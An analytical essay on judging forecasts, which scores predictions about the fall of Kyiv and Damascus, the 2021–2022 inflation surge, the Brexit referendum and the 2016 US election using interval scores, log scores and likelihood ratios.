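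Russia's bad plan is a good explanation of why the invasion failed, but it doesn't justify the forecasters' confidence. To be 90% sure that Kyiv would fall within weeks, a forecaster had to be at least 90% sure that Russia would carry out a sensible plan competently or that Ukraine would collapse anyway. If combat is as hard to predict as Renz and the podcast's guests believe, prewar forecasts should have been nearer 50%. Cohen and O'Brien's motives don't affect whether they quoted the analysts correctly.

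Rutland's point about timing is stronger. Russia still held 18% of Ukraine when he wrote in October 2024, and he thought future historians would call the war a Russian victory if it ended then. Strachan concedes that some early predictions looked sounder by 2024. Analysts could defend having said that Russia was the stronger side, but not having said that Kyiv would fall in days.

### Was Kabul a misleading guide to Kyiv?

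Richard Hanania, who had correctly expected the invasion, wrote afterwards that he thought it "might be like the fall of Kabul", with the weaker side melting away. He said he had overlooked that the Afghan government was losing territory even with American support, whereas Ukraine had been holding its own in the Donbas since 2014. Both facts were public before the invasion, so he could have rejected the comparison without hindsight.

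His account shows that Kabul misled at least one careful forecaster, but it is weak evidence about the rest. In the articles that Cohen and O'Brien collected, the most common comparison was with Baghdad in 2003, which suggests a government falling to overwhelming air power and fast armoured columns rather than because its soldiers decline to fight. Anatoly Karlin, a Russian nationalist writer who also foresaw the invasion, predicted that Ukrainian resistance would collapse within a week. Once the war had begun, he defended his forecast by comparing Russia's progress with the American advance on Baghdad.

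A forecaster who used Kabul's fall in 2021 as a precedent would have expected Kyiv to fall quickly. Choosing a precedent for Kabul could have led to the opposite mistake. After Soviet troops left Afghanistan in 1989, the government they had backed lasted more than three years. That looked like the closest precedent for 2021 because it involved the same country, a departing superpower and an Islamist insurgency, but a forecaster who relied on it would have expected a slow collapse.

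People who correctly predicted that Russia would attack were no better at forecasting the fighting, and may have been worse. Edward Luttwak, who had ruled out an invasion, was right that Ukraine would be very hard to conquer. Hanania and Karlin predicted the invasion but expected an easy Russian victory. Expecting an easy victory made an invasion seem more likely, because a country has more reason to start a war it thinks it can win easily. Putin seems to have reasoned this way too, so the people who best predicted his decision may have been those who also underestimated Ukraine's army.

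### Damascus: eleven days

On 27 November 2024, rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham attacked government positions west of Aleppo in northern Syria. They held most of the city within three days, took Hama on 5 December and entered Damascus on 8 December, as President Bashar al-Assad fled to Moscow.

Many governments in the region had been acting as if Assad had won the civil war that began in 2011. The Arab League readmitted Syria in May 2023, after more than eleven years of suspension. States have less reason to repair relations with a ruler they expect to lose power soon, so the readmission is a rough sign that officials expected Assad to stay. It can't be scored like the forecasts for Kabul and Kyiv because it doesn't come with a probability.

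Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has not yet happened, shows how low a reasonable forecast of Assad's fall could have been. To the 13 full years of war he had survived, the rule adds one imaginary year in which he fell and one in which he survived. That gives 1 in 15, or about 7% a year. If the chance was the same every day, the probability that he would fall between 26 November and the end of 2024 was about 0.7%. As in Kabul, that calculation could not account for an army that might stop fighting all at once.

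The loss of Aleppo should have changed the forecast a great deal, but it did not settle the matter, because Assad had recovered from a run of defeats in 2015 with Russian air support. Suppose that on 1 December a forecaster thought there was a 30% chance that the army was dissolving, as in Kabul, and a 70% chance that it would regroup. She gave Hama, which the government had kept throughout the war, an 80% chance of falling within the week if the army was dissolving and 15% if it wasn't. When Hama fell on 5 December, her 30% should have risen to about 70%:

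(0.30 × 0.80) ÷ (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.15) ≈ 0.70

That would have left three days to act. A forecaster who waited until the rebels reached the suburbs of Damascus would have had only hours.

The governments in Kabul and Damascus fell faster than expected, while Kyiv's outlasted the forecasts. A rule such as "governments fall faster than people think" would have made the forecasts for Kyiv even worse. The Cipher Brief's *What Analysts Missed Before Russia’s Invasion* suggests that American analysts and generals are bad at judging whether foreign soldiers will fight. They overrated the Iraqi and Afghan armies they had trained and underrated Ukraine's.

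In both Afghanistan and Ukraine, the force with more troops on paper did far worse than expected. In July 2021 Biden compared 300,000 Afghan troops with some 75,000 Taliban, an advantage of four to one, and Russia had a similar advantage over Ukraine in active troops. Cohen and O'Brien give three earlier examples of armies that observers overrated: Russia before its war with Japan in 1904, Italy in 1940 and Iraq in 1990. But they chose those wars because conventional wisdom had been wrong about them. Estimating how often troop numbers mislead would also require a list of wars in which the army that looked stronger won as quickly as expected.

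## The inflation surge of 2021–2022: judging a range

US inflation peaked at 7.0% in June 2022, according to the Federal Reserve's *Recent Economic and Financial Developments* (2023), and it went higher in Britain and the euro area. At the end of 2020, most professional forecasters expected about 2% or less. Forecasters rarely predict a quantity exactly, so missing the number is not much of a failure in itself. It also matters how wide a range they gave and how much probability they put on a result as extreme as the one that occurred.

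### Middle values

The Federal Reserve (the Fed), America's central bank, measures inflation by the prices of personal consumption expenditures (PCE). "Core" inflation leaves out food and energy, whose prices swing more than most. All figures in the table are percentages. The American figures compare prices in the fourth quarter with those a year earlier, while the European Central Bank (ECB) figures are calendar-year averages and use a different index, so each row can be compared only with its own outcomes.

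| Forecaster | 2021, from late 2020 | 2021, from mid-2021 | 2021 outcome | 2022, from late 2020 | 2022, from mid-2021 | 2022, from late 2021 | 2022 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fed officials | 1.8 | 3.4 | 5.8 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 6.0 |
| US professional forecasters (core) | 1.8 | 2.3 | 4.9 | 1.7 | – | – | 5.2 |
| ECB staff | 1.0 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 8.4 |
| Forecasters surveyed by the ECB | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 | – | 8.4 |

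The first row gives the median projection by Federal Reserve officials, starting with the *Summary of Economic Projections* (2021) from the December 2020 meeting. The second row comes from the Philadelphia Fed's quarterly survey, starting with *Slower Near-Term Growth but Brighter Outlook for Employment* (2020), and the last row comes from the ECB's surveys, ECB (2020) and ECB (2021). The American outcomes are revised figures from the *Summary of Economic Projections* (2025). First estimates were a few tenths of a percentage point lower, so using them would make the misses slightly smaller.

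During 2021, Fed officials raised their inflation forecast for that year at every quarterly round, from 1.8% to 5.3%. Over the same period they raised their forecast for 2022 only from 1.9% to 2.6%, because they expected the surge to pass. That July, the Federal Reserve's *Monetary Policy Report* (2021) attributed the surge partly to bottlenecks and "other largely transitory factors". Private forecasters made the same mistake. The Blue Chip consensus, an average of commercial forecasts, was never more than 0.2 percentage points from the officials' median in 2021, according to Federal Reserve figures. In November 2021 the Bank of England expected British inflation to peak at about 5% in April 2022, but it reached 11.1% that October.

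### The Fed's 70% range

The Fed publishes its officials' lowest and highest projections. This range shows only how far officials disagree. The Fed noted in December 2020 that its officials' projections differed from one another by much less than the average forecast error of the past 20 years.

A better range to judge is one that should contain the outcome about 70% of the time. To build it, the Fed takes the typical size of past forecasters' errors and adds it to and subtracts it from the median. One can score it with the formula used for the COVID-19 models, which adds the width of the range to a penalty for missing. For a 70% range the penalty is 2/0.3, or 6.67, for every point by which the outcome falls outside. The December 2020 range for 2021 ran from 0.9% to 2.7%, so it scores

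1.8 + 6.67 × (5.8 − 2.7) = 22.5

and lower is better. The later ranges in the table come from the Federal Reserve projections of June 2021 and the Federal Reserve projections of that December.

| Forecast | Lowest to highest official | 70% range | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020, for 2021 | 1.2–2.3 | 0.9–2.7 | 5.8 | 22.5 |
| June 2021, for 2021 | 3.0–3.9 | 2.6–4.2 | 5.8 | 12.3 |
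| December 2020, for 2022 | 1.5–2.2 | 0.9–2.9 | 6.0 | 22.7 |
| June 2021, for 2022 | 1.6–2.5 | 1.1–3.1 | 6.0 | 21.3 |
| December 2021, for 2022 | 2.0–3.2 | 1.7–3.5 | 6.0 | 18.5 |

All five ranges missed, but they were forecasts of only two outcomes from a single surge, so the misses, like the experts' misses on COVID-19 cases, were not separate failures.

Suppose Ivo forecasts every December that next year's inflation will equal this year's, with a range as wide as the Fed's. For 2021 he forecasts 0.3% to 2.1% and scores 26.5, worse than the Fed. For 2022 he forecasts 4.4% to 6.2%, which contains the outcome, and scores 1.8 against the Fed's 18.5. His rule fails in 2023, because inflation fell by more than half. The Fed's forecast for 2022 was therefore poor even by this undemanding standard, though nobody could have known in advance that Ivo's rule would work that year.

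The 70% range was narrow because it was based on forecast errors from 2000 to 2019, when American inflation was mostly stable. The range also does not show how likely an extreme result is. If forecast errors follow a bell curve, the December 2020 range implies a chance of about 1 in 500,000 that inflation would reach 5.8% in 2021. A curve with fatter tails (Student's *t* with three degrees of freedom) can have the same 70% range but imply a chance of about 1 in 170.

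Officials also say whether they are more uncertain than usual and which way they think the risks lean. In December 2020 they thought the risks leaned towards lower inflation. By June 2021 all 18 were more uncertain than usual, and 13 thought the risks leaned towards higher inflation. The published range kept its historical width and stayed centred on the median, so it did not reflect these views. Even a range twice as wide would have ended at 4.1% for 2022, below actual inflation.

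Part of the difficulty is that each official submits the single most likely outcome, as the Federal Reserve (2021) explained that August. An official who thinks 2% is most likely, but sees a fair chance of 5% and almost no chance of −1%, should still submit 2%. Her average expectation would be higher than 2%, and her range should extend further above 2% than below it.

### The chance of 4% or more

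The Philadelphia Fed's survey comes closer to what one needs, because respondents divide 100% among ten ranges for core inflation. The top range, 4% or more, turned out to be right for both years. Financial Advisor's *Why did almost nobody see inflation coming* reported that in May 2021 the group gave it a 0.5% chance for that year. The unrounded figure is 0.48%, and its log score is

ln(0.0048) = −5.34

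where zero is perfect.

| Survey | Year forecast | Chance given to 4% or more | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | 2021 | 0.04% | −7.82 |
| May 2021 | 2021 | 0.48% | −5.34 |
| May 2021 | 2022 | 0.18% | −6.32 |
| November 2021 | 2022 | 2.43% | −3.72 |
| Even spread over the ten ranges | either | 10% | −2.30 |

The 0.04% is an average across respondents. Their probabilities for the top range can have added up to only one or two percentage points, so nearly all of them must have given it zero, which would make their individual log scores minus infinity.

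The even spread does well in a high-inflation year but would do badly in most others, so the historical record is a fairer benchmark. Core inflation stayed below 4% in each of the 30 years from 1991 to 2020. From that record, Laplace's rule, used earlier for Assad's government, gives a 1 in 32 chance, or about 3%, that core inflation would be at least 4% the next year. Its log score is −3.47, better than the survey's in every row. By November 2021 the respondents thought it more likely than not that core inflation for 2021 would be at least 4%, yet they gave the same result in 2022 a lower probability than the historical rule would have given it before the surge began.

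### Reading a forecast from bond prices

Investors did no better at anticipating the surge. The US Treasury sells ordinary bonds and also bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices. The gap between their yields, called the breakeven rate, is the inflation rate at which both would earn the same. At the end of 2020 the five-year breakeven rate was about 2%. Consumer prices rose by about 4.5% a year over the next five years.

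A breakeven rate is not a pure forecast, because it has three parts:

breakeven = expected inflation + payment for inflation risk − payment for poor liquidity

Buyers of ordinary bonds want extra yield for the risk that high inflation will erode the bonds' value, which raises the breakeven. Buyers of inflation-linked bonds want extra yield because those bonds are harder to sell quickly, which lowers it. In March 2020, investors who needed cash sold inflation-linked bonds, and the five-year breakeven fell below 0.5%, although few economists expected prices to stay almost flat for five years.

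Inflation swaps avoid some of the liquidity problem. In a swap, one party pays a fixed rate and the other pays whatever inflation turns out to be. The fixed rate still includes a payment for risk, however. Suppose investors see a 10% chance of 6% inflation and a 90% chance of 2%, so they expect 2.4% on average. If they value a dollar twice as much when inflation is high, because their other investments do badly then, the swap rate will be about 2.7%. Someone who reads that rate as a forecast will overestimate the inflation investors expect by about 0.3 percentage points.

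These payments usually amount to a few tenths of a point, so they cannot explain a miss of two and a half points. A more serious limitation, as with share prices in early 2020, is that a single price gives an average and no range. Contracts on separate levels of inflation can show the range, but Kalshi, the exchange that now lists them, opened only in July 2021, after the surge had begun.

### How much was energy?

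The central banks and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) have since studied their forecasting errors. Most of the disagreement is about how much of the error came from energy prices, which forecasters have never been good at predicting.

*What explains recent errors in the inflation projections*, an ECB study (Chahad, Hofmann-Drahonsky and colleagues, 2022), attributed about three-quarters of the errors from the start of 2021 to March 2022 to wrong assumptions, above all about energy prices. *An updated assessment of short-term inflation projections by Eurosystem and ECB staff* (Chahad, Hofmann-Drahonsky and colleagues, 2023) found that accuracy worsened after Russia invaded Ukraine and improved at the end of 2022. Other institutions and private forecasters underestimated euro-area inflation by similar amounts.

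Energy explains much less of the American miss. In December 2020 Fed officials expected 1.8% for both headline and core inflation in 2021. The headline forecast was 4.0 points too low and the core 3.1 points too low. Core prices make up roughly seven-eighths of the index, so they account for about two-thirds of the headline error. Energy contributed to the core error too, because more expensive fuel raises the cost of making and moving other goods, but probably not enough to bring energy's share of the headline error to three-quarters.

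Koch and Noureldin (2023), in *How We Missed the Inflation Surge*, examined the IMF's forecasts for a large group of countries from early 2021 to the third quarter of 2022, and focused on core inflation for this reason. The misses were already large before the invasion of Ukraine. They point to a stronger recovery in demand than the IMF had expected, the strain this put on supply chains, a shift in spending from services to goods, and tight labour markets. They also found that the IMF's forecasters revised too slowly as new data came in. The Fed, whose five successive forecasts for 2021 were each higher than the last, seems to have done the same, as does the Metaculus crowd, which was slow to lower its probability that Kyiv would fall.

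Koch and Noureldin found that, among advanced economies, the countries that had announced the largest relief spending in 2020 tended to have the largest errors in core inflation forecasts for 2021. This suggests that forecasters could have done better with what they knew, but Koch and Noureldin caution that the result depends on a few big economies.

The Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former Fed chair, to review its forecasting. *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024) found that the Bank's forecasts had become much less accurate, but so had those of other central banks and British forecasters. Bernanke thought unusually large errors were probably inevitable. A later paper, *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025), compares the Bank's inflation forecasts with common benchmarks and finds them still accurate by that standard, despite the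 recent errors.

Doing no worse than other forecasters is a weak defence when everyone relies on similar models and data. The economists Buiter and Rahbari (2024) argue instead that forecasts have not obviously become worse, because inflation was also higher. By their figures, the IMF's errors for 2021 and 2022 were 2.5 and 5 times their 2010–2019 average, while inflation was 1.3 and 2.5 times its earlier level, respectively. But this means the errors roughly doubled relative to inflation.

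### Do the assumptions excuse the miss?

ECB staff take their energy prices from financial markets and forecast what inflation will be if those prices prove right. If they are judged on that conditional forecast, only the remaining quarter of the error is theirs. This is a sensible way to look for faults in a model, but it does not clear the staff entirely. Chahad, Hofmann-Drahonsky and colleagues (2024), in *The empirical performance of ECB/Eurosystem staff inflation projections since 2000*, found that the projections were slow to change and occasionally biased, particularly for inflation without energy and food.

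A trade union negotiating a two-year pay deal in 2021 needed to know what inflation would be, whatever happened to gas prices. A central bank can base its central forecast on any energy price, but its range should allow for that assumption being wrong. Suppose a model's own errors are typically 0.9 percentage points, and errors from wrong energy price assumptions are typically 1.2 points. If the two are unrelated, the total error is typically √(0.9² + 1.2²), or 1.5 points, and a 70% range should extend about that far on each side of the central forecast. The Fed's ranges already include past energy surprises, so the Fed can't justify their width by saying that its forecasts assumed a particular energy price.

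Fed officials' assumptions about interest rates make the miss look worse. Each official's forecast assumes the policy that official thinks best, and in December 2021 the median official planned to have the Fed's rate at 0.9% by the end of 2022. The Fed actually raised it to about 4.4%. Higher rates tend to reduce inflation, so if officials had assumed the larger increase, they should have forecast inflation even lower than 2.6%. The difference is probably small, because rate rises take a year or more to have their full effect.

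### Summers, Blanchard and the missing recession

In February 2021, Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, and Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the IMF, warned that President Biden's $1.9 trillion relief plan was too large for an economy that was already recovering and could cause inflation. In March, Summers gave three outcomes a one-third chance each: inflation would accelerate significantly, the Fed would prevent this by tightening monetary policy enough to risk a recession, or the economy would grow rapidly without an inflation problem.

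If Summers's first scenario is counted as a forecast of at least 4% core inflation, its log score is −1.10, far better than the survey's −5.34 two months later. But Summers gave no threshold and only a vague period of several years. He also expected stagnation along with the inflation, whereas unemployment was 3.6% at the end of 2022. Blanchard was right about the danger of inflation but less right about its cause. In a 2023 study with Bernanke, he found that energy prices, food prices and shortages had caused most of the early surge, and that the overheated labour market he had worried about became important only later.

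Summers then overestimated how much unemployment it would take to bring inflation down. In June 2022 he said it would take five years of unemployment above 5%, or one year at 10%. By the end of 2024 inflation was 2.5% and unemployment 4.2%. Many others made the same mistake. Slides from the White House's National Economic Council (NEC, 2024) compare the Blue Chip consensus forecast of December 2022 with what happened in 2023.

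| 2023 | Forecast | First reported outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | −0.1% | 3.1% |
| Unemployment, fourth quarter | 4.7% | 3.7% |
| Inflation | 2.7% | 2.7% |

The commercial forecasters got inflation exactly right but expected a stagnant economy that never came, so their accuracy is little evidence that they understood why inflation fell. Fed officials, who had earlier underestimated inflation, now overestimated it. In mid-2023 their projections for core inflation that year ranged from 3.6% to 4.5%, and Buiter and Rahbari give the outcome as 3.2%.

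### Wider ranges and fewer forecasts

Bernanke's 12 recommendations to the Bank of England included publishing alternative scenarios and dropping its fan charts, which show the range of likely outcomes as shaded bands around the forecast. He thought the charts had weak foundations and that the public paid them little attention. Scenarios are easier to understand and can draw attention to a risk that a central forecast doesn't show. But if the Bank gives no probabilities for them, nobody can check afterwards whether it took the bad ones seriously enough.

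The Fed calculates its ranges from past forecasting errors, so they widened automatically once those errors included 2021 and 2022. Its 70% range for the following year's inflation was one percentage point either side of the median in June 2021 and 1.7 points in June 2025. That month officials' median forecast for 2026 was 2.4%, with a range of 0.7% to 4.1%. A year later the median had risen to 3.6%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *FOMC Summary of Economic Projections for the Personal Consumption Expenditures Inflation Rate* (2026). That is inside the 2025 range, but a range of the old width would have ended at 3.4%.

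The Fed may soon publish less. Its new chair, Kevin Warsh, submitted no interest-rate projection in June 2026 and began a review of how the Fed communicates (Saphir, 2026, *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path ‘dot,’ launches communications review*). Hoffman (2026), in *The Fed’s forecasts keep missing, so it may stop making them*, thinks Warsh is probably right that the chart of officials' rate projections is more trouble than it is worth. That chart covers interest rates, but if the Fed also dropped its inflation projections, outsiders could no longer tell whether its inflation ranges had become wide enough.

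## The Brexit referendum: what one outcome can show

A referendum has only two possible results, whereas an inflation forecast can miss by a little or a lot. On 23 June 2016, Britain voted to leave the European Union by 51.9% to 48.1%. Shortly before the vote, the superforecasters had given Leave a 23% chance. Scott Alexander, on Slate Star Codex, thought this was close to the best anyone could have done. Western Independent's *Not so Superforecasting* (2016), which puts their last figure at 24%, called the forecast an unacceptable failure given the claims made about superforecasters.

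### Forecasts before the vote

In June, Portfolio Adviser reported that the chance of Leave implied by bookmakers' odds had risen from 15% to between 33% and 43% within weeks. By the eve of the vote it had fallen to 24% at Ladbrokes and 25% at William Hill, according to Business Insider's *The betting markets show just a 24% chance of a Brexit*. The superforecasters never put the chance of Leave above about 40%.

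The statistical model behind Number Cruncher Politics' *Referendum reflection* gave Leave a 25% chance. The 1,740 people who answered Good Judgment Open's *Will a majority of voters in Britain's upcoming referendum elect to remain* (2016) also gave it 25%. That site stopped counting forecasts an hour after polling stations opened, so its closing forecast, unlike those on Kabul, was not influenced by news of the result. All these forecasters could see the betting odds, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks.

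Fisher and Shorrocks (2016), in *Final combined EU Referendum forecast*, collected the available forecasts on the evening of 22 June.

| Source | Leave's expected share | Chance of Leave |
|---|---|---|
| Bookmakers | 46.5% | 23% |
| Volunteer forecasters | 46.0% | 26% |
| Prediction markets | – | 27% |
| Models based on polls | 47.5% | 32% |
| Academics and other experts | 44.9% | 38% |
| Polls | 49.4% | 44% |
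| Surveys asking voters who would win | 48.0% | 45% |
| Mean | 46.7% | 34% |

The two highest figures aren't probabilities. The 44% for the polls reflects how many recent polls had Leave ahead, and the 45% is the share of voters who expected Leave to win, with the undecided split evenly. Of the actual probabilities, the experts' were the closest to the result, but their survey was at least two weeks old.

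The odds moved further towards Remain during polling day, before any votes were counted. Betfair's implied chance of Remain rose from 77% to 86%, according to IBTimes UK's *EU referendum*. It was 88% about half an hour before voting ended at 10pm, according to *Brexit Shows Betting Markets Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Slade, 2016). Accounts differ on the odds at the close. *Remember this from June 23/24 2016* (PoliticalBetting, 2018) puts the chance of Leave at 6.5%, while *Was there a bubble for Remain* (Auld, 2024) puts it at around 10%. PredictIt's traders were at 16%, according to Lincoln Daily News.

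Traders had some new information by then. Nigel Farage, leader of the anti-EU party UKIP, had conceded defeat, and at 10:02pm YouGov published a poll with Remain ahead by 51.6% to 48.4%. According to PoliticalBetting, many people trusted it as much as an exit poll, and exit polls had been right at three general elections in a row. But YouGov had only re-interviewed people it had questioned the day before.

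### Why the polls were closer than the odds

A poll estimates votes and the odds estimate the chance of winning, so a narrow lead in the polls can go with long odds. Auld and Linton (2017), in *The behaviour of betting and currency markets*, list seven polling averages from the last two days, which gave Remain a mean lead of 2 points, or roughly 51 to 49. They also calculate that final-week polls at the six general elections from 1992 to 2015 were typically 2.66 points out on the Conservative share. If errors of that size follow a bell curve, Leave's chance was

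1 − Φ((50 − 49) ÷ 2.66) ≈ 35%

where Φ is the share of the curve below a given number of standard deviations. The polls turned out to be about 3 points too low on Leave's share, which is an ordinary error.

Forecasters had reasons to put Leave's chances below 35%. Fisher and Shorrocks noted that telephone polls leaned more towards Remain than online ones. In the final week, telephone polls by ComRes and ORB had Remain at least 6 points ahead, while online polls by TNS and Opinium had Leave ahead by 2 points and 1 point. But an online poll by Populus had Remain 10 points ahead. Bettors also remembered Scotland's independence referendum of 2014, when the polls were close and the odds correctly favoured the status quo. The Conversation's *Brexit betting odds* (2016) cited that precedent to argue that Leave was unlikely to become the favourite.

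These reasons can perhaps justify 24% on the eve, but the odds at the close are much harder to defend. YouGov's last poll had Leave at 48.4%, 1.6 points short of winning. Giving Leave a 10% chance from there means assuming a typical polling error of about 1.3 points, half the usual error at general elections, even though pollsters had far less practice with referendums. This would be a reason to doubt the closing odds even if Remain had won.

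### Many bets on Leave, most of the money on Remain

William Hill reported just before the vote that 66% of the money was on Remain but 69% of individual bets were on Leave, according to City A.M.'s *EU referendum*. On polling day the average bet at Ladbrokes was £400 on Remain and £70 on Leave, according to Zee News' *Brexit poll*. International Adviser concluded that the larger bets had biased the odds towards Remain.

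That may be true, but the betting figures don't show it. A bookmaker who wants the same profit whichever side wins sets odds so that each side's implied probability matches its share of the money. Ladbrokes reported three-quarters of stakes on Remain and a 76% chance of Remain, so the second figure adds little to the first. Bets on a favourite also tend to be larger because each pound staked wins less. At Ladbrokes' polling-day odds of 1/10 on Remain and 6/1 on Leave, a £400 bet on Remain would win £40 and a £70 bet on Leave would win £420.

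The number of bets on Leave isn't a forecast either. Someone who expects Remain to win but gives Leave a 30% chance has reason to bet on Leave at 3/1, because those odds are worth taking whenever the chance is above 25%. Hjalmar Kvam of William Hill, who put Remain's chance at 86 to 87%, told The Independent that the many small bets still worried him. Small bettors had also backed a Conservative majority in 2015, when bookmakers thought it wouldn't happen. Two contests are too few to show that counting bets works better than counting money.

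### Three hours behind the count

The count is a more thorough test of the markets than the final result, because traders had 382 local results to react to. Auld and Linton worked out what a careful trader could have concluded as each one arrived. They started with the political scientist Chris Hanretty's estimates of Leave's share in almost every area, published on 7 June, and shifted them to agree with YouGov's 48.4%. They then allowed for a typical national error of 5 points, nearly twice the error at general elections. When Leave beat its estimates in the areas that had declared, the model raised the estimates for the rest, by an amount based on how far constituencies had shared polling errors at past general elections.

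By 1:17am ten areas had declared. Leave had beaten its estimate in eight of them, and by an average of 3.2 points across all ten. Adding 3.2 to 48.4 gives 51.6%, enough to win. The main version of the model put Leave's chance at 95% by 1:44am, after 15 results, and at 99% by 2:03am. The BBC called the result at 4:39am. *The British Pound on Brexit night*, by Wu, Wheatley and Sornette, used a simpler method and found that the first 20 results were enough for high confidence.

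To compare the currency market with Betfair, Auld and Linton converted the pound's price into a probability that Remain would win. They took $1.499 as the pound's value if Remain was certain to win and $1.345 if Leave was, so a price of $1.42 implied a chance of about 50%. On this measure, the pound lagged the model by 185 minutes on average, and Betfair lagged it by 113 minutes. A University of Cambridge press release described an hour in which traders could have profited by selling pounds and hedging on Betfair.

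Later estimates of that one-hour lead are smaller. Auld's 2024 account has both markets reacting about three hours late, and *Betting and financial markets are cointegrated on election night* (Auld, 2022) found betting ahead of currency by only minutes or tens of minutes. The Betfair times in the earlier version seem to have been off by an hour, since 113 minutes plus 60 is 173. People who cite the study as proof that bettors were much quicker than currency traders are therefore relying on a superseded figure.

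Traders reacted to individual results, but not enough. The pound fell sharply after Sunderland voted heavily for Leave, according to *Cyber-Risks in Paper Voting* (2019). London South East reported that Ladbrokes had Leave as the 4/6 favourite by 2:10am, but those odds imply a chance of at most 60%, while the model's estimate was already 99%. According to PoliticalBetting, Leave became the favourite on Betfair just after 3am, lost its lead when the first London results came in, and then regained it.

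Auld calculates that prices this slow make sense only if traders thought a surprise in one area was almost no guide to the others, with a correlation of 0.01 or less, compared with about 0.3 at general elections. Traders had reasonable grounds to wait for London, because a swing to Leave in Sunderland might have gone with a swing to Remain in the capital. Auld and Linton tested a version of their model in which surprises carried over more strongly between areas with similar expected votes, and it gave Leave a 95% chance even earlier, at 1:15am. But they built the model knowing who had won, and one night can't show how often a model like theirs would give the losing side a 95% chance.

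### Biased or unresponsive?

Fry and Brint (2017), in *Bubbles, Blind-Spots and Brexit*, looked for bias in the pre-vote odds. They treated the odds on Remain like a share price and tested for a bubble, in which a price keeps climbing to compensate buyers for the growing risk of a crash. They found no bubble in the bookmakers' odds but found one in the polls, which therefore overstated support for Remain. Correcting the polls for the bubble gave Leave a win by 50.6% to 49.4%, though they published this a year after the vote. They also found the odds "remarkably unresponsive" to polls that showed a close contest.

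Auld, by contrast, concludes that a bubble for Remain lasted well into the night. The two conclusions are compatible, because by "bubble" Auld means a widely shared false belief, which can hold a price at the wrong level without the climb that Fry and Brint tested for. Bianchetti, Galli and colleagues (2016), in *Brexit or Bremain?*, ran a similar test on financial prices before the vote and found no bubble in currencies or shares, but signs of one in interest rates and credit. Number Cruncher Politics, looking back, thought it would have been very hard to make Leave the favourite on the available data. That is probably right, but a forecaster could have favoured Remain and still given Leave a 35% chance.

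### How much one result counts

Suppose Jana said 50%. To find how strongly the result favours her over the superforecasters, divide the probability she gave to what happened by the probability they gave:

0.50 ÷ 0.23 ≈ 2.2

This is called a likelihood ratio. A reader who first thought Jana and the superforecasters equally likely to have the right number should now favour Jana by about 2 to 1. A reader who was at least 70% sure that the superforecasters had the right number should still favour them, though less strongly. The last two columns of the table give the probability that the forecaster's number was right rather than Jana's, assuming that one of the two was.

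| Chance given to Leave | Ratio in Jana's favour | If the reader began at 50% | If the reader began at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 23% | 2.2 to 1 | 32% | 65% |
| Betfair at the close, 10% (Auld) | 5 to 1 | 17% | 44% |
| Betfair at the close, 6.5% (PoliticalBetting) | 7.7 to 1 | 12% | 34% |
| An invented forecaster, 1% | 50 to 1 | 2% | 7% |

Even someone who had been certain of Leave would gain only 4.3 to 1 over the superforecasters (1 ÷ 0.23), the most any rival could gain. The average forecast that Fisher and Shorrocks published, 34%, gains 1.5 to 1. If Remain had won, the superforecasters would have gained about 1.5 to 1 over Jana, and few people would have thought that this proved much.

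The result is stronger evidence against the markets. The drop from 24% on the eve to 10% at the close made their forecast worse by a factor of 2.4, slightly more than the gap between the superforecasters and Jana. A ratio of 5 or 8 to 1 is still only moderate evidence, but the polling arithmetic and the slow reaction to the count strengthen it considerably.

No exact threshold marks when one outcome discredits a forecast, but arithmetic gives a rough guide. If a reader will dismiss a forecaster only when a rival who said 50% gave the outcome at least 20 times the probability, the forecast must have been 2.5% or lower. Cutting the reader's trust in the forecaster from 80% to 10% takes a ratio of 36 to 1, which means a forecast of about 1.4%. The superforecasters gave Leave a 23% chance, and the criticism they received would have been deserved if they had said 1% or less.

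### Can anything prove a 23% forecast wrong?

One objection is that this lets forecasters off too easily, since anyone who stays between 10% and 90% can answer every failure by pointing out that unlikely things sometimes happen. Number Cruncher Politics defended its 25% chance of Leave this way, saying the figure had meant only that Remain was the favourite. A week after the vote, Good Judgment Open (2016) asked its users whether Brexit was an unlikely event that happened to occur or one whose odds most forecasters had underestimated. It is impossible to tell which from the result alone.

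The usual reply is to test a forecaster's whole record together. After the vote, the journalist Robert Armstrong suggested to Philip Tetlock, in an interview quoted by Western Independent, that the superforecasters' success on Scotland now looked like luck. Tetlock agreed that this would be plausible if they had forecast only those two votes, but they had a much longer record. Likelihood ratios for unrelated events multiply. If a forecaster gave five such events a 23% chance each and all five happened, the ratio in favour of someone who said 50% each time would be (0.50 ÷ 0.23)⁵, or about 49 to 1, which is about as damaging as giving 1% to a single event that then happened.

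The reply is sound, but it helps only forecasters who publish many comparable numbers. Even for them, a good average can hide poor forecasts on the few questions that matter most, which was Western Independent's complaint. The reply is also little help with betting odds on national referendums in Britain, because the country had held only two before 2016, in 1975 and 2011.

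## The 2016 US presidential election: when forecasts fail together

Multiplying likelihood ratios works only if the events are unrelated. Before the US presidential election of 8 November 2016, several sites published a probability for each of the fifty states and the District of Columbia. These forecasts amount to fewer than 51 separate tests, because the polls in most of the close states were wrong in the same direction and nearly all the forecasters relied on those polls.

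A state's electoral votes nearly always go to whoever wins the state, and a candidate needs 270 of the 538 to win. Donald Trump won 306 and Hillary Clinton 232, although she won the national popular vote by 2.1 percentage points.

### The final forecasts

FiveThirtyEight, the statistician Nate Silver's site, gave Trump a better chance of winning than any other prominent forecaster. Its final forecast was 28.6%, according to The Independent's *Final forecast from Nate Silver's 538 ups Clinton's chances of victory*. The New York Times (2016) gave him 15%, which it compared to the chance that a professional kicker misses a 37-yard field goal. The table also includes figures from Good Judgment Open (2016), HuffPost, BuzzFeed News' *Grading The 2016 Election Forecasts* (2016) and Good Authority's *Which election forecast was the most accurate?* (2016).

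| Forecast | Method | Chance of a Trump win |
|---|---|---|
| FiveThirtyEight | Model based on polls | 29% |
| Good Judgment Open | Crowd | 24% |
| Hypermind | Prediction market | about 22% |
| The New York Times | Model based on polls | 15% |
| PredictWise | Prices from Betfair, PredictIt and Hypermind, combined | 11% |
| Slate | Model based on polls | 10% |
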